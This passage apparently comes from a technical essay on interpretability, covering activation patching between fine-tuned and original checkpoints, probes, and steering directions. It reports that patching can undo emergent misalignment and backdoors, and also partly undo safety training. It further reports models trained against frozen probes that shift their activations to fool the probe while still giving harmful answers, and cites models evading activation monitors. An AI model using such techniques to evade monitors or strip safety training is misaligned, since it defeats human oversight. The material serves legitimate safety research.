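If fine-tuning leaves the later layers able to use old activations, supplying those activations might undo its effects. In a November 2026 paper, Sharma and Trivedi tested this on thirteen pairs of checkpoints. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of its predecessor, both for the prompt and for every word of the answer as the model wrote it. They repeated this layer by layer to see where the old behaviour came back. They call the tendency to revert "representational inertia". Fine-tuning never trains the later layers on the old activations, so the models could instead have produced gibberish or kept their new behaviour.

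Their most promising use for it was repairing emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They took a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. An AI judge rated 35.6 per cent of its answers to general questions as misaligned. Replacing its activations at layer 19 with the original model's reduced this to 13.5 per cent, and doing the same at layer 20 reduced it to 5.0 per cent.

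Medical advice needed a deeper patch to recover. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge gave it 46.5 with the patch at layer 19 and 58.3 at layer 20, compared with 81.9 for the original model. Patches at these layers removed most of the general misalignment but left much of the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning had taught, while deeper patches removed both.

Patching in the original model's activations also suppressed two backdoors (behaviours set off by a trigger phrase), but only when the patch came past the middle of the network. The same kind of patch could partly undo safety training and bring back knowledge that developers had tried to remove, though the extent varied between models.

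A large enough disturbance might stop any trained behaviour, so Sharma and Trivedi ran controls. In a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the original model's activations for the same text cut misaligned answers from 35 per cent to 4 per cent at layer 10 and to between 0 and 3 per cent from layer 12 on. Random noise of the same size and random rotation of the difference between the two models' activations each left the rate between 23 and 39 per cent at every layer. Activations from unrelated text left the model unable to answer coherently.

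Another control tests whether a single direction can account for such a change. Instead of replacing each activation, the researchers added the average difference between the two checkpoints' activations, using the same vector at every position. In one safety-trained model, replacing the activations undid most of the trained behaviour, while adding the average difference changed it by only 3 percentage points. In another, adding the average difference had no measurable effect. This happened even though the difference was similar from prompt to prompt.

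Adding the same vector everywhere preserves the word-to-word variation in the fine-tuned activations, and later layers may respond to that variation. The average difference did have a clear effect after narrow fine-tuning, perhaps because a narrow dataset can reward the same shift on every input, while broader training has to teach a model to treat different inputs differently. Subtracting the two averages therefore may not isolate what fine-tuning changed.

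Across 29 combinations of models and behaviours, neither the size of the change in activations nor the layers with the largest weight changes reliably predicted how deep the patch had to be.

Since a reversal alone doesn't locate the change, Sharma and Trivedi also patched fine-tuned activations into the original models. For power-seeking and for accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions, the two kinds of patch crossed the halfway point within about three layers of each other, so the early layers seem to contain most of the change. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, the fine-tuned activations never produced the full effect in two of the models.

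Emergent misalignment showed the gap between the two directions of patching most clearly. Patching the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model removed the behaviour by layers 10 to 17, but patching fine-tuned activations into the original model produced it only when most of the layers were fine-tuned. This makes sense if the behaviour depends on a chain of steps, because breaking any one step would stop it but producing it would take all of them. Patching only in the first direction would therefore make the change seem much shallower than it is.

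The test with shuffled answer options, described earlier, showed that what the receiver seems to have kept may come from the donor. When the researchers used only the fine-tuned models' own activations, they found that only part of the supposedly removed knowledge had survived. The same doubt applies to the repair of emergent misalignment, because the original model's activations may already encode a harmless reply by layer 19, and the fine-tuned layers may only convert it into text. The repair shows that those layers can use the original activations, but it doesn't show that the good behaviour had remained dormant in the fine-tuned model.

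A patch can also make one behaviour revert without fully restoring the rest of the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, patching at layer 8 made misaligned answers much rarer, but a judge found only 47 per cent of the answers closer in content to the original model's than to the fine-tuned model's. At layer 14 the figure was 94 per cent. Measuring only one behaviour can therefore overstate how fully the answers have reverted.

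In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) found that patching activations from an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model raised the probability of the answers people prefer, mainly when the patches were made in the middle layers. The study covers one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers. A regression meant to confirm the result selected layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, meaning that larger changes at that layer were associated with smaller effects. The study adds only a little to the evidence that fine-tuning's effects are concentrated in the middle of a network.

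All these patches replace a whole layer's activations. Whole layers can remain compatible even when one direction has changed its role, as the hand-altered networks in the previous section showed.

### When a probe's score becomes the training signal

So far, the fine-tuning had nothing to do with the directions under test. Some researchers have instead trained models on a probe's score, which puts direct pressure on the probe's direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from September 2026, did this for harmfulness in two models and for dishonesty in a third. At each step, the model writes some answers, and a probe scores the activation h at every word, with a score z(h) above 0 meaning "harmful" or "dishonest". For a single probe, the model's weights then change to reduce

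loss = average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × (drift from the original model)

The first term is zero once every activation is on the good side of the probe's threshold by at least 1. The second penalises changes to the model's answers on harmless requests.

When the researchers kept the probe frozen, its loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, and their harmfulness score never fell below 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together along the probe's direction until both lay on the harmless side of its threshold. A new probe could still tell them apart about as well as before.

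The shift made the threshold fail, but it did not necessarily remove the concept from the old direction. Suppose training turns every activation h into h − cw, where w is the probe's direction. Every score falls by the same amount, so the threshold no longer works, but the differences between scores stay the same and harmful answers still score higher than harmless ones. The quantity that an interchange intervention uses, (h_source − h_base) · w, doesn't change either. If the shift was this simple, a swap along the old direction would transfer the same difference as before, and the effect of the swap would show whether the later layers still respond to that difference.

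In other runs, the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, using the same labeled texts but new activations. Harmful answers became much rarer, and the third model's honesty score on a test that pressures models to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The updated harmfulness probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original directions.

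Many different probes can read the same concept, so a perpendicular probe direction after training does not show that the concept itself moved. Each round of training penalises the direction that the current probe uses, which favours other directions in the next probe. The angle between probes needs a baseline from repeated fits to an unchanged model. In an earlier experiment on toxicity, probes trained on different examples of the same model's activations already had low cosines with each other.

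That experiment comes from Wehner and Fritz (2025), *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been through safety training, to give fewer toxic replies to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, a judge picked the best and the worst, and training made the model prefer the best one. The judge was a separate program that reads text, one probe, or ten probes. They then measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic reply above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, which is 0.5 for a probe no better than chance and 1 for a perfect probe.

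| Judge during training | Toxic replies (%) | AUC of the judge's probes | AUC of other old probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In Wehner and Fritz's experiments, 23 per cent of the replies were toxic before training. The frozen probes used as judges still worked very well after training, and toxicity became hardest to read in the run that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and call the results noisy, so the ranking of the conditions may change if the runs are repeated.

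Two differences may explain why this result doesn't match the failure of frozen probes in the later paper. Wehner and Fritz report AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every activation by the same amount along the probe's direction would not lower it. Their probes also only chose between finished replies, so training never directly rewarded the model for moving its activations, whereas training in the later paper did. In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz added a probe's score directly to the training loss. The probes in the loss then had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after ordinary training, and new probes reached 0.96 to 0.97. Both papers cite work in which models learned to evade monitors of their activations while keeping the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

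Neither paper reports a causal test of whether a model uses the direction that its probe reads. The closest experiment, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, deleted the direction that refusals depend on. This made an ordinary safety-trained model's answers far more harmful, but changed the harmfulness score by at most 0.07 in the models trained with updated probes. Their safer behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the usual refusal direction, which is unsurprising because they openly refused no more than 1 per cent of harmful requests.

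In the models trained with updated probes, new probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those for the original models. The paper presents this continued readability as good for oversight, and it may be good for monitoring. But the representations could have any of several roles and still produce the same AUCs. A model that has learned to resist pressure to lie still has to recognise the pressure, so the direction that once led to a lie might now lead to an objection. The later layers might also ignore the direction, or use it as before while something else overrides it.

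The probe may not measure whether the answer is harmful. One of the trained models answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe, and a newly trained probe gave its highest harmfulness scores to the word "bomb" in the recipe. The dishonesty probes have a related problem, since they were built from examples of a model instructed to deceive. On the test where honesty improved, their AUC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

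We could narrow this down by moving the component along the direction from a run on a dishonest answer into a run on an honest one, in both the original model and the trained model, with the direction refitted for the trained model. If the swap made the original model more likely to lie and the trained model more likely to object, the direction's role would have reversed. If it affected only the original model, the trained model would probably have stopped using that direction, though the checks for backups and copies would still be needed.

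### Reading and steering directions

Such a test needs a choice of direction, and the best one for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this in three chat models from different families. They compared a whole range of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. When λ is very large, w_λ points in the direction of Δμ. As λ gets smaller, the formula gives more weight to directions along which the activations within each class vary little, and this usually makes a better probe.

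A two-entry example shows why the purposes differ. Let h = (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it isn't, and n is noise. The average difference lies along (1, 0), but a probe along that direction outputs c + n. A probe along (1, −1)/√2 subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise. The table gives the effect of moving the activation one unit along each direction, both when the later layers use only the first entry and when they subtract the second entry from it.

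| Direction | What a probe reads | Effect if later layers use h1 | Effect if later layers use h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | c + n | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, −1)/√5 | 0.89c + 0.45n | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 0.71c | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The best direction for reading depends only on the activations, while the best direction for steering also depends on the later layers. Fine-tuning could change those layers from using h1 to using h1 − h2 without changing the activations at this layer. Every probe on those activations would work as before, but the best steering direction would be different.

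In the real models, a direction could seem to have a strong effect only because it disrupts the model's predictions in general, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the average difference had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. In all three models, steering worked best with directions closer to the average difference. The same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

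How much this mattered varied between the two concepts. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the average difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the average difference, and a direction between the two did 27 to 56 per cent better. Much of that improvement disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering. They calculated all their directions from the formula, so the exact figures may not apply to probes trained in the usual way.

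*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* supports the same conclusion with 50 concepts in four model families. The later layers were sensitive to only a small part of the activation space, equivalent to about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and this part changed with the context. Linear probes overlapped with it less than average differences did. As described earlier, confining probes to this part improved steering. The improvement was 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while detection got only 3 per cent worse.

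An interchange intervention uses the same direction to read the value from the source and write it into the base. In the two-entry example, suppose we swap along the best probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2, from a source with the concept into a base without it. The first entry should rise by 2, but it rises by only 1 because the other half of the change goes into the second entry. If the later layers use only the first entry, the swap leaves them halfway between the two values. A researcher who swaps along a probe's direction and finds a weak effect after fine-tuning might conclude that the model has stopped using the concept, when the direction was never good for writing it. Running the same swap on the original model would reveal this.

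Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between their three models using linear maps learned from neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own probes. Transferred average differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the probe did. These models come from different developers and differ far more than two checkpoints of one model, but even with a fitted map, directions transferred more reliably for detecting a concept than for changing the model's behaviour.

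## How far a test result reaches

Suppose a researcher swaps the component along a direction 500 times and the network gives the predicted answer every time. Statistics can estimate how often the next 500 swaps would succeed. But a larger sample can't test the assumptions needed to conclude that the direction explains the network's behaviour, or that it will still do so on unfamiliar inputs or after more training.

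### What 500 successes exclude

If the researcher draws 500 swaps independently at random from all the swaps of interest, and a share p of that whole set would succeed, the chance that all 500 succeed is p⁵⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent for p = 0.994 and 0.004 per cent for p = 0.98. If all 500 do succeed, the researcher can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the success rate across the whole set is at least 99.4 per cent.

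The test result doesn't rule out one failure in every 200 swaps. At that rate, a million swaps would include 5,000 failures, and all of them might involve one rare construction on which the direction never works.

The bound is weaker if some of the swaps shouldn't have changed the answer, because those would have succeeded even at a location the network ignores. If only half of the 500 swaps should have changed it, the 250 successes among them exclude only success rates below 98.8 per cent. The calculation also fails if the swaps weren't independent. For example, 500 swaps made by combining 25 bases with 20 sources test the network on only 45 inputs.

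### Testing that changes as it goes

Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing, which gives luck many chances to produce a good result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, derives bounds that allow for this. The starting point is to state two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions, so that the score estimates a definite average. If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within

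√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow for checking after every swap, Asiaee replaces δ with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These smaller error probabilities add up to δ over all possible stopping points, so the researcher can stop at any of them.

This bound is valid but looser than necessary, because it ignores how little the scores vary. In Asiaee's alternative, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money for each candidate failure rate m and bets on every swap at odds that are fair if m is correct. If m is correct, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so we can reject any m for which it does. Under Asiaee's limit on stakes, each success multiplies the capital by at most 1 + m/2. After 500 successes, the capital has passed 20 units for every m above about 1.2 per cent.

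| Method, for 500 successes out of 500 | Lowest success rate not excluded (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation, number of swaps fixed in advance | 99.4 |
| Hoeffding bound, number of swaps fixed in advance | 93.9 |
| Hoeffding bound, stopping at any time | 87.1 |
| Betting bound, stopping at any time | 98.8 |

A researcher who finds a failure will want to try similar swaps, but including them in the average distorts it. For example, the "same relation?" network with the new output rule departs from the original high-level model in the quarter of swaps that leave both pairs different. If a researcher notices this and then draws 70 per cent of later swaps in the usual way and 30 per cent from the failing kind, failures make up 0.7 × 25 + 30 = 47.5 per cent of the later sample. Measured interchange accuracy is then 52.5 per cent instead of 75.

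Asiaee corrects this by multiplying each score by a weight:

w = (probability of the swap under the stated distribution) / (probability with which the researcher drew it)

Weighting the failing swaps by 25/47.5 brings the estimated failure rate back to 25 per cent. Because 70 per cent of the draws still follow the stated distribution, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a few rare swaps can't dominate the average.

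The correction makes it legitimate to search for failures, but it doesn't save computation. In five matched runs, certifying a success rate of at least 90 per cent took a median of 1,217 swaps with ordinary sampling and 3,800 when earlier failures guided the sampling. Even showing that a poor explanation scored below 70 per cent took fewer swaps with ordinary sampling, with a median of 88 compared with 118.

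A certificate also covers only the kind of swap the researcher chose. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits, kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and tested the smaller network as a high-level model of the original. Each test replaced the values of some shared units in both networks with their values on another image, then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of replacement, the networks agreed 99 per cent of the time, and the betting method certified at least 90 per cent agreement after 64 tests. When the chance was 50 per cent, they agreed only 69 per cent of the time. Reporting only one of these agreement rates would mislead readers about how well the small network describes the large one.

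### What a causal claim assumes

Asiaee also tested sets of attention heads in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. Sets of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads each restored between 96 and 97 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name. More data would narrow the intervals around these figures but would not show which set is the mechanism. Asiaee accepts that the method deals with estimation and not with identification, which is the question of whether the evidence and stated assumptions together leave only one answer.

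Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should list those assumptions, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. For activation patching, they name three:

- The components under test account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not open a pathway that is normally dormant.
- The behavioural measure captures the property of interest.

For causal abstraction, the alignment map must also remain correct under intervention, and the search must have found a real correspondence rather than a statistical accident.

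The three-unit network and the duplicated units showed how the two assumptions about pathways can fail. Failures of the measure can be harder to notice. If we record only whether the model writes "is" or "are", we count a swap as a success even when the model writes nonsense after the right verb. The alignment map can also fail, as it did in the hand-built "same relation?" network when an intervention set both h1 and h2 to 5.

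Some claims don't need all of these assumptions. We can show that a direction has some role in a task without having found every other pathway. But we need to have found them all before claiming that the network carries the variable only in that direction, or concluding from a failed swap that a fine-tuned network no longer uses the variable.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, describe what remains undecided as an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't show which one, but a magnet will. Similarly, neither ordinary inputs nor a probe distinguishes the original "same relation?" network from the one with duplicated units, but deleting h1 and h2 does.

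Some researchers argue that patching shows only that a component is sufficient to change the output, and that whether it was necessary on a given input is a counterfactual question that needs stronger evidence. This seems too pessimistic for deterministic networks, since a researcher can rerun the same input with the component removed. But the researcher must still choose what to hold fixed during the rerun. If later layers compensate, the component may be unnecessary when they are free to respond and necessary when they aren't, so the researcher has to say which case the claim covers.

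According to Joshi and colleagues, a causal result can transfer to a new setting if the mechanisms it depends on are the same there, or if we know how they differ. It may be reasonable to assume they are the same when a network receives new inputs but its weights haven't changed. After fine-tuning, the mechanisms may be different, so we can't justify applying the old result by assuming that they aren't.

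### Two audits of published claims

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers, including the ones on distributed alignment search, Alpaca and the illusion in GPT-2. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Three partly analyzed what would happen if an assumption failed. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately discussing the claim's assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two, which treated the score and the assumptions separately, were both critiques of existing methods.

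One person did this coding, and Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random. Two coders then audited 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence that papers leave their assumptions unstated, but it can't show how common this is.

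In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength partly by its verb, so a claim that used "encodes" could count as counterfactual. They acknowledge that such verbs may be just convention, and the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

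An explanation that identifies the right mechanism should help predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks by trying to predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly, without looking at the correct answer.

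Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses a variable that distributed alignment search has already located. In the name-completion task, this variable records whether the right answer is the first or the second name. They take its activation from the new sentence and swap it into the model's runs on many familiar sentences it had completed correctly. If the model picks the name in the corresponding position each time, the variable is working as usual, and they predict that the model's answer to the new sentence is right.

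They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the last word of the prompt. Each cell in the table gives a method's AUC on familiar inputs, then on changed ones.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
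| Name completion, names in another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Instruction following, prompt rephrased | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar inputs, the probe was the best of the three on two of these tasks, but on changed inputs it was worst or tied for worst on all four. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings that Huang and colleagues tried. The probe's location explains part of the difference. When they trained the same kind of probe on the causal variable instead of the last word, its AUC for names in another language rose from 0.61 to 0.81.

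The advantage was smallest on the exam, where the researchers knew least about the mechanism. The exam covers subjects from law to algebra, but their high-level model described only the multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, the language model's confidence predicted slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

Locations with higher interchange accuracy generally gave better predictions, but this did not hold near 100 per cent, where some early-layer locations predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables at these locations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A variable can therefore pass a swap test and still be of little use for predicting when the model will fail.

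This is some of the best evidence that localised variables matter beyond the inputs used to find them, but its scope is limited. The method predicts whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be, and it requires running the model on the new input first. The weights also stayed the same throughout.

### Predicting a network through further training

Geiger and colleagues argue that predicting how a system will behave as it continues to learn requires an account of how it learns. Neither a correct account of the algorithm it now implements nor an understanding of the causal role its representations now play is enough.

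A network with two weights, which computes h = ux and outputs y = vh, shows why. The output equals the input when u = 1 and v = 1, and also when u = 10 and v = 0.1. In both versions h carries x, and replacing h with its value from a source input makes the network output the source's x, so a high-level model with one variable describes both perfectly. Each version then takes one step of gradient descent on a single example, where x = 1 and the output should be 0, with a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss.

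| Version | Weights before (u, v) | Weights after (u, v) | Output for x = 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Unequal weights | 10, 0.1 | 9.999, 0 | 0 |
| Unequal weights, v frozen | 10, 0.1 | 9.999, 0.1 | 1.00 |

After the training step, h keeps nearly all of its effect in the first version but loses all of it in the second, even though h still carries x perfectly there. The results differ because the step changes v in proportion to h, which is ten times as large in the second version. The high-level model does not include the scale of h because the scale did not affect behaviour before training.

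Even a complete description of the present network, which would include the scale, isn't sufficient, because the second and third versions are identical before training and differ only in which weights training may change. LoRA also limits what training can change, so we need to know the fine-tuning method too.

Geiger and colleagues expect explanations to predict better when their vehicles are native to how the system works, and they cite results from Huang and colleagues that concern new inputs. Geiger and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment for the case of further training. A direct test would use a swap experiment and a description of the planned fine-tuning to predict which directions will keep their roles, then check those predictions after the fine-tuning.

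### Fine-grained and coarse-grained sameness

To check such predictions, we need to decide what counts as the same role. On the strictest view, a direction's role includes all its causal relations. Almost any fine-tuning changes some weight before or after the direction, so it changes the role at least slightly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that if the high-level description of a network is the network itself, only a network with exactly the same weights matches it.

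The case for the strict view is that we don't know in advance which details will matter. The scale of h, for example, had no effect on behaviour until training made it decisive. The strict view also prevents a researcher from choosing a description under which nothing has changed. But if every fine-tune changes every role, the answer to whether a role survived is always no, which doesn't help anyone decide whether an old probe or intervention will still work.

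The alternative is to count only the relations in a chosen high-level model. Explanations always leave something out, and nobody says a heart has a new function because it beats slightly faster after exercise. But whether a role has changed can then depend on which model is chosen. In the earlier network, which now answers "yes" only if both pairs match, the role of h1 and h2 is the same as before if the model includes only the facts that they carry the first pair's relation and that this relation affects the answer, but it has changed if the model also includes the rule for combining the two relations.

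Accepting a match at any level of description doesn't solve this problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* proves that two networks with the same outputs always have descriptions that correspond one to one at some level, because we can describe each network as a single step from input to output. Having the same mechanism would then mean only having the same behaviour, so the paper fixes a level of abstraction before making any comparison.

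A verdict that depends on a choice isn't arbitrary if the researcher makes that choice for a reason and before seeing the results. Joshi and colleagues give examples of how the purpose can determine the choice. A yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary still separates the two classes. Steering needs the subspace that holds the concept, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual elements within that subspace. A fine-tune that mixes two concepts inside one subspace might therefore preserve what a classifier needs but make an editing method fail.

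### Sameness by degrees

Block suspected that roles are similar by degrees, and interchange accuracy is a natural way to measure how similar they are. We could fix a high-level model and a task, score both checkpoints, and call the role preserved to the extent that the scores agree. Graded scores can be more informative than a yes or no. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations*, for example, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.01 to the counting algorithms.

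However, two networks can get the same score for different reasons. The network with the new output rule and the one with duplicated units both scored 75 per cent, so comparing them requires separate scores for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't.

The degree also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The new-rule network's score of 75 per cent assumes that half of the bases have a mismatched second pair. The same network would score 95 per cent if only 10 per cent of them did, and 100 per cent if none did. Someone who uses it only on inputs without a mismatched second pair can reasonably say that the role hasn't changed for their purposes, but should describe those inputs when telling anyone else.

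Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model ten times, and each round changes the result of a different 4 per cent of swaps. Each checkpoint agrees with the previous one on 96 per cent of swaps, but the last agrees with the original model on only 60 per cent. If we call every neighbouring pair "the same", we seem committed to calling the original and the last checkpoint the same too. Comparing each checkpoint with the original avoids this problem.

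These problems are reasons not to treat graded sameness as a kind of identity, but researchers can still use it as a measurement if they state the high-level model, the task and the mix of swaps. For example, another researcher can check the claim that "the direction still changes verb number in 97 per cent of swaps on news text", and a user can act on it.

### Whether the same role means the same thing

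What a direction represents may change even if its role inside the network stays exactly the same. When Geiger and colleagues say that a unit represents two faces as having the same expression, they assume that the network's inputs already represent faces and that its output already means yes or no. The internal role only places the unit between those inputs and that output. If the inputs come to stand for something else, the unit can represent something different while keeping the same role.

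Fine-tuning can change the earlier layers so that a representation encodes something different, while the later layers work as before. Suppose the activations h1 and h2 used to encode whether the first two objects had the same shape, and now encode whether they have the same colour. Putting the new activations into the old network on the same inputs would not reveal the change if every test pair with matching shapes also had matching colours. Ordinary swaps would miss it for the same reason. To detect it, we need pairs that match in shape but not in colour.

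The input domain can also change while the network stays the same. If the "same relation?" network, which used to receive faces, is connected to a sensor that codes arrows as up or down, every swap gives the same result as before. The unit could now represent sameness of direction, or it could have represented sameness in general all along. Geiger and colleagues favour the general reading only if the system handles the new cases correctly. If it failed on arrows, they would conclude that the unit represented sameness at best within a limited domain.

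Philosophical theories of content disagree about what a unit represents when a network's sensor is changed so that arrows activate the unit instead of faces. In Harman's version of conceptual role theory, the objects that cause a state are part of its role, so changing the sensor changes the role even if nothing inside the network changes. In Block's weaker version, the internal role stays the same but the reference may differ. For Dretske, a state's content depends on what learning recruited it to indicate, so the unit may continue to represent faces, wrongly, until further training recruits it for arrows. Swapping activations inside the network cannot decide between these theories, because they do not differ about what happens there.

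A related problem arises when a direction keeps its effects but responds to slightly different inputs. For example, a language model might be fine-tuned on British newspapers, which often write "the team are". The component that used to be high only for grammatically plural subjects could then be high for "the team" as well, while the later layers still turn a high value into a plural verb. The direction may now misrepresent "team" as plural, or it may now represent something else, such as whether the writer thinks of the subject as several people.

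Geiger and colleagues discuss this choice in general terms. We can describe a network using a simple high-level model that makes a few errors, and say that the network misrepresents some inputs, or use a more complicated model with the exceptions built in, and say that it makes no errors. They suggest preferring the simple model because it may predict new cases better, and because the larger system may treat the exceptions as mistakes and correct them. In the British case, training rewarded "the team are", which favours the view that the direction's content has changed. If the same habit had appeared by accident in a model whose developers were training it to write "the team is", calling it an error would be more natural. The activations and the results of every swap could be identical in the two models, so deciding what the direction means after fine-tuning also requires looking at what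 the training rewarded.
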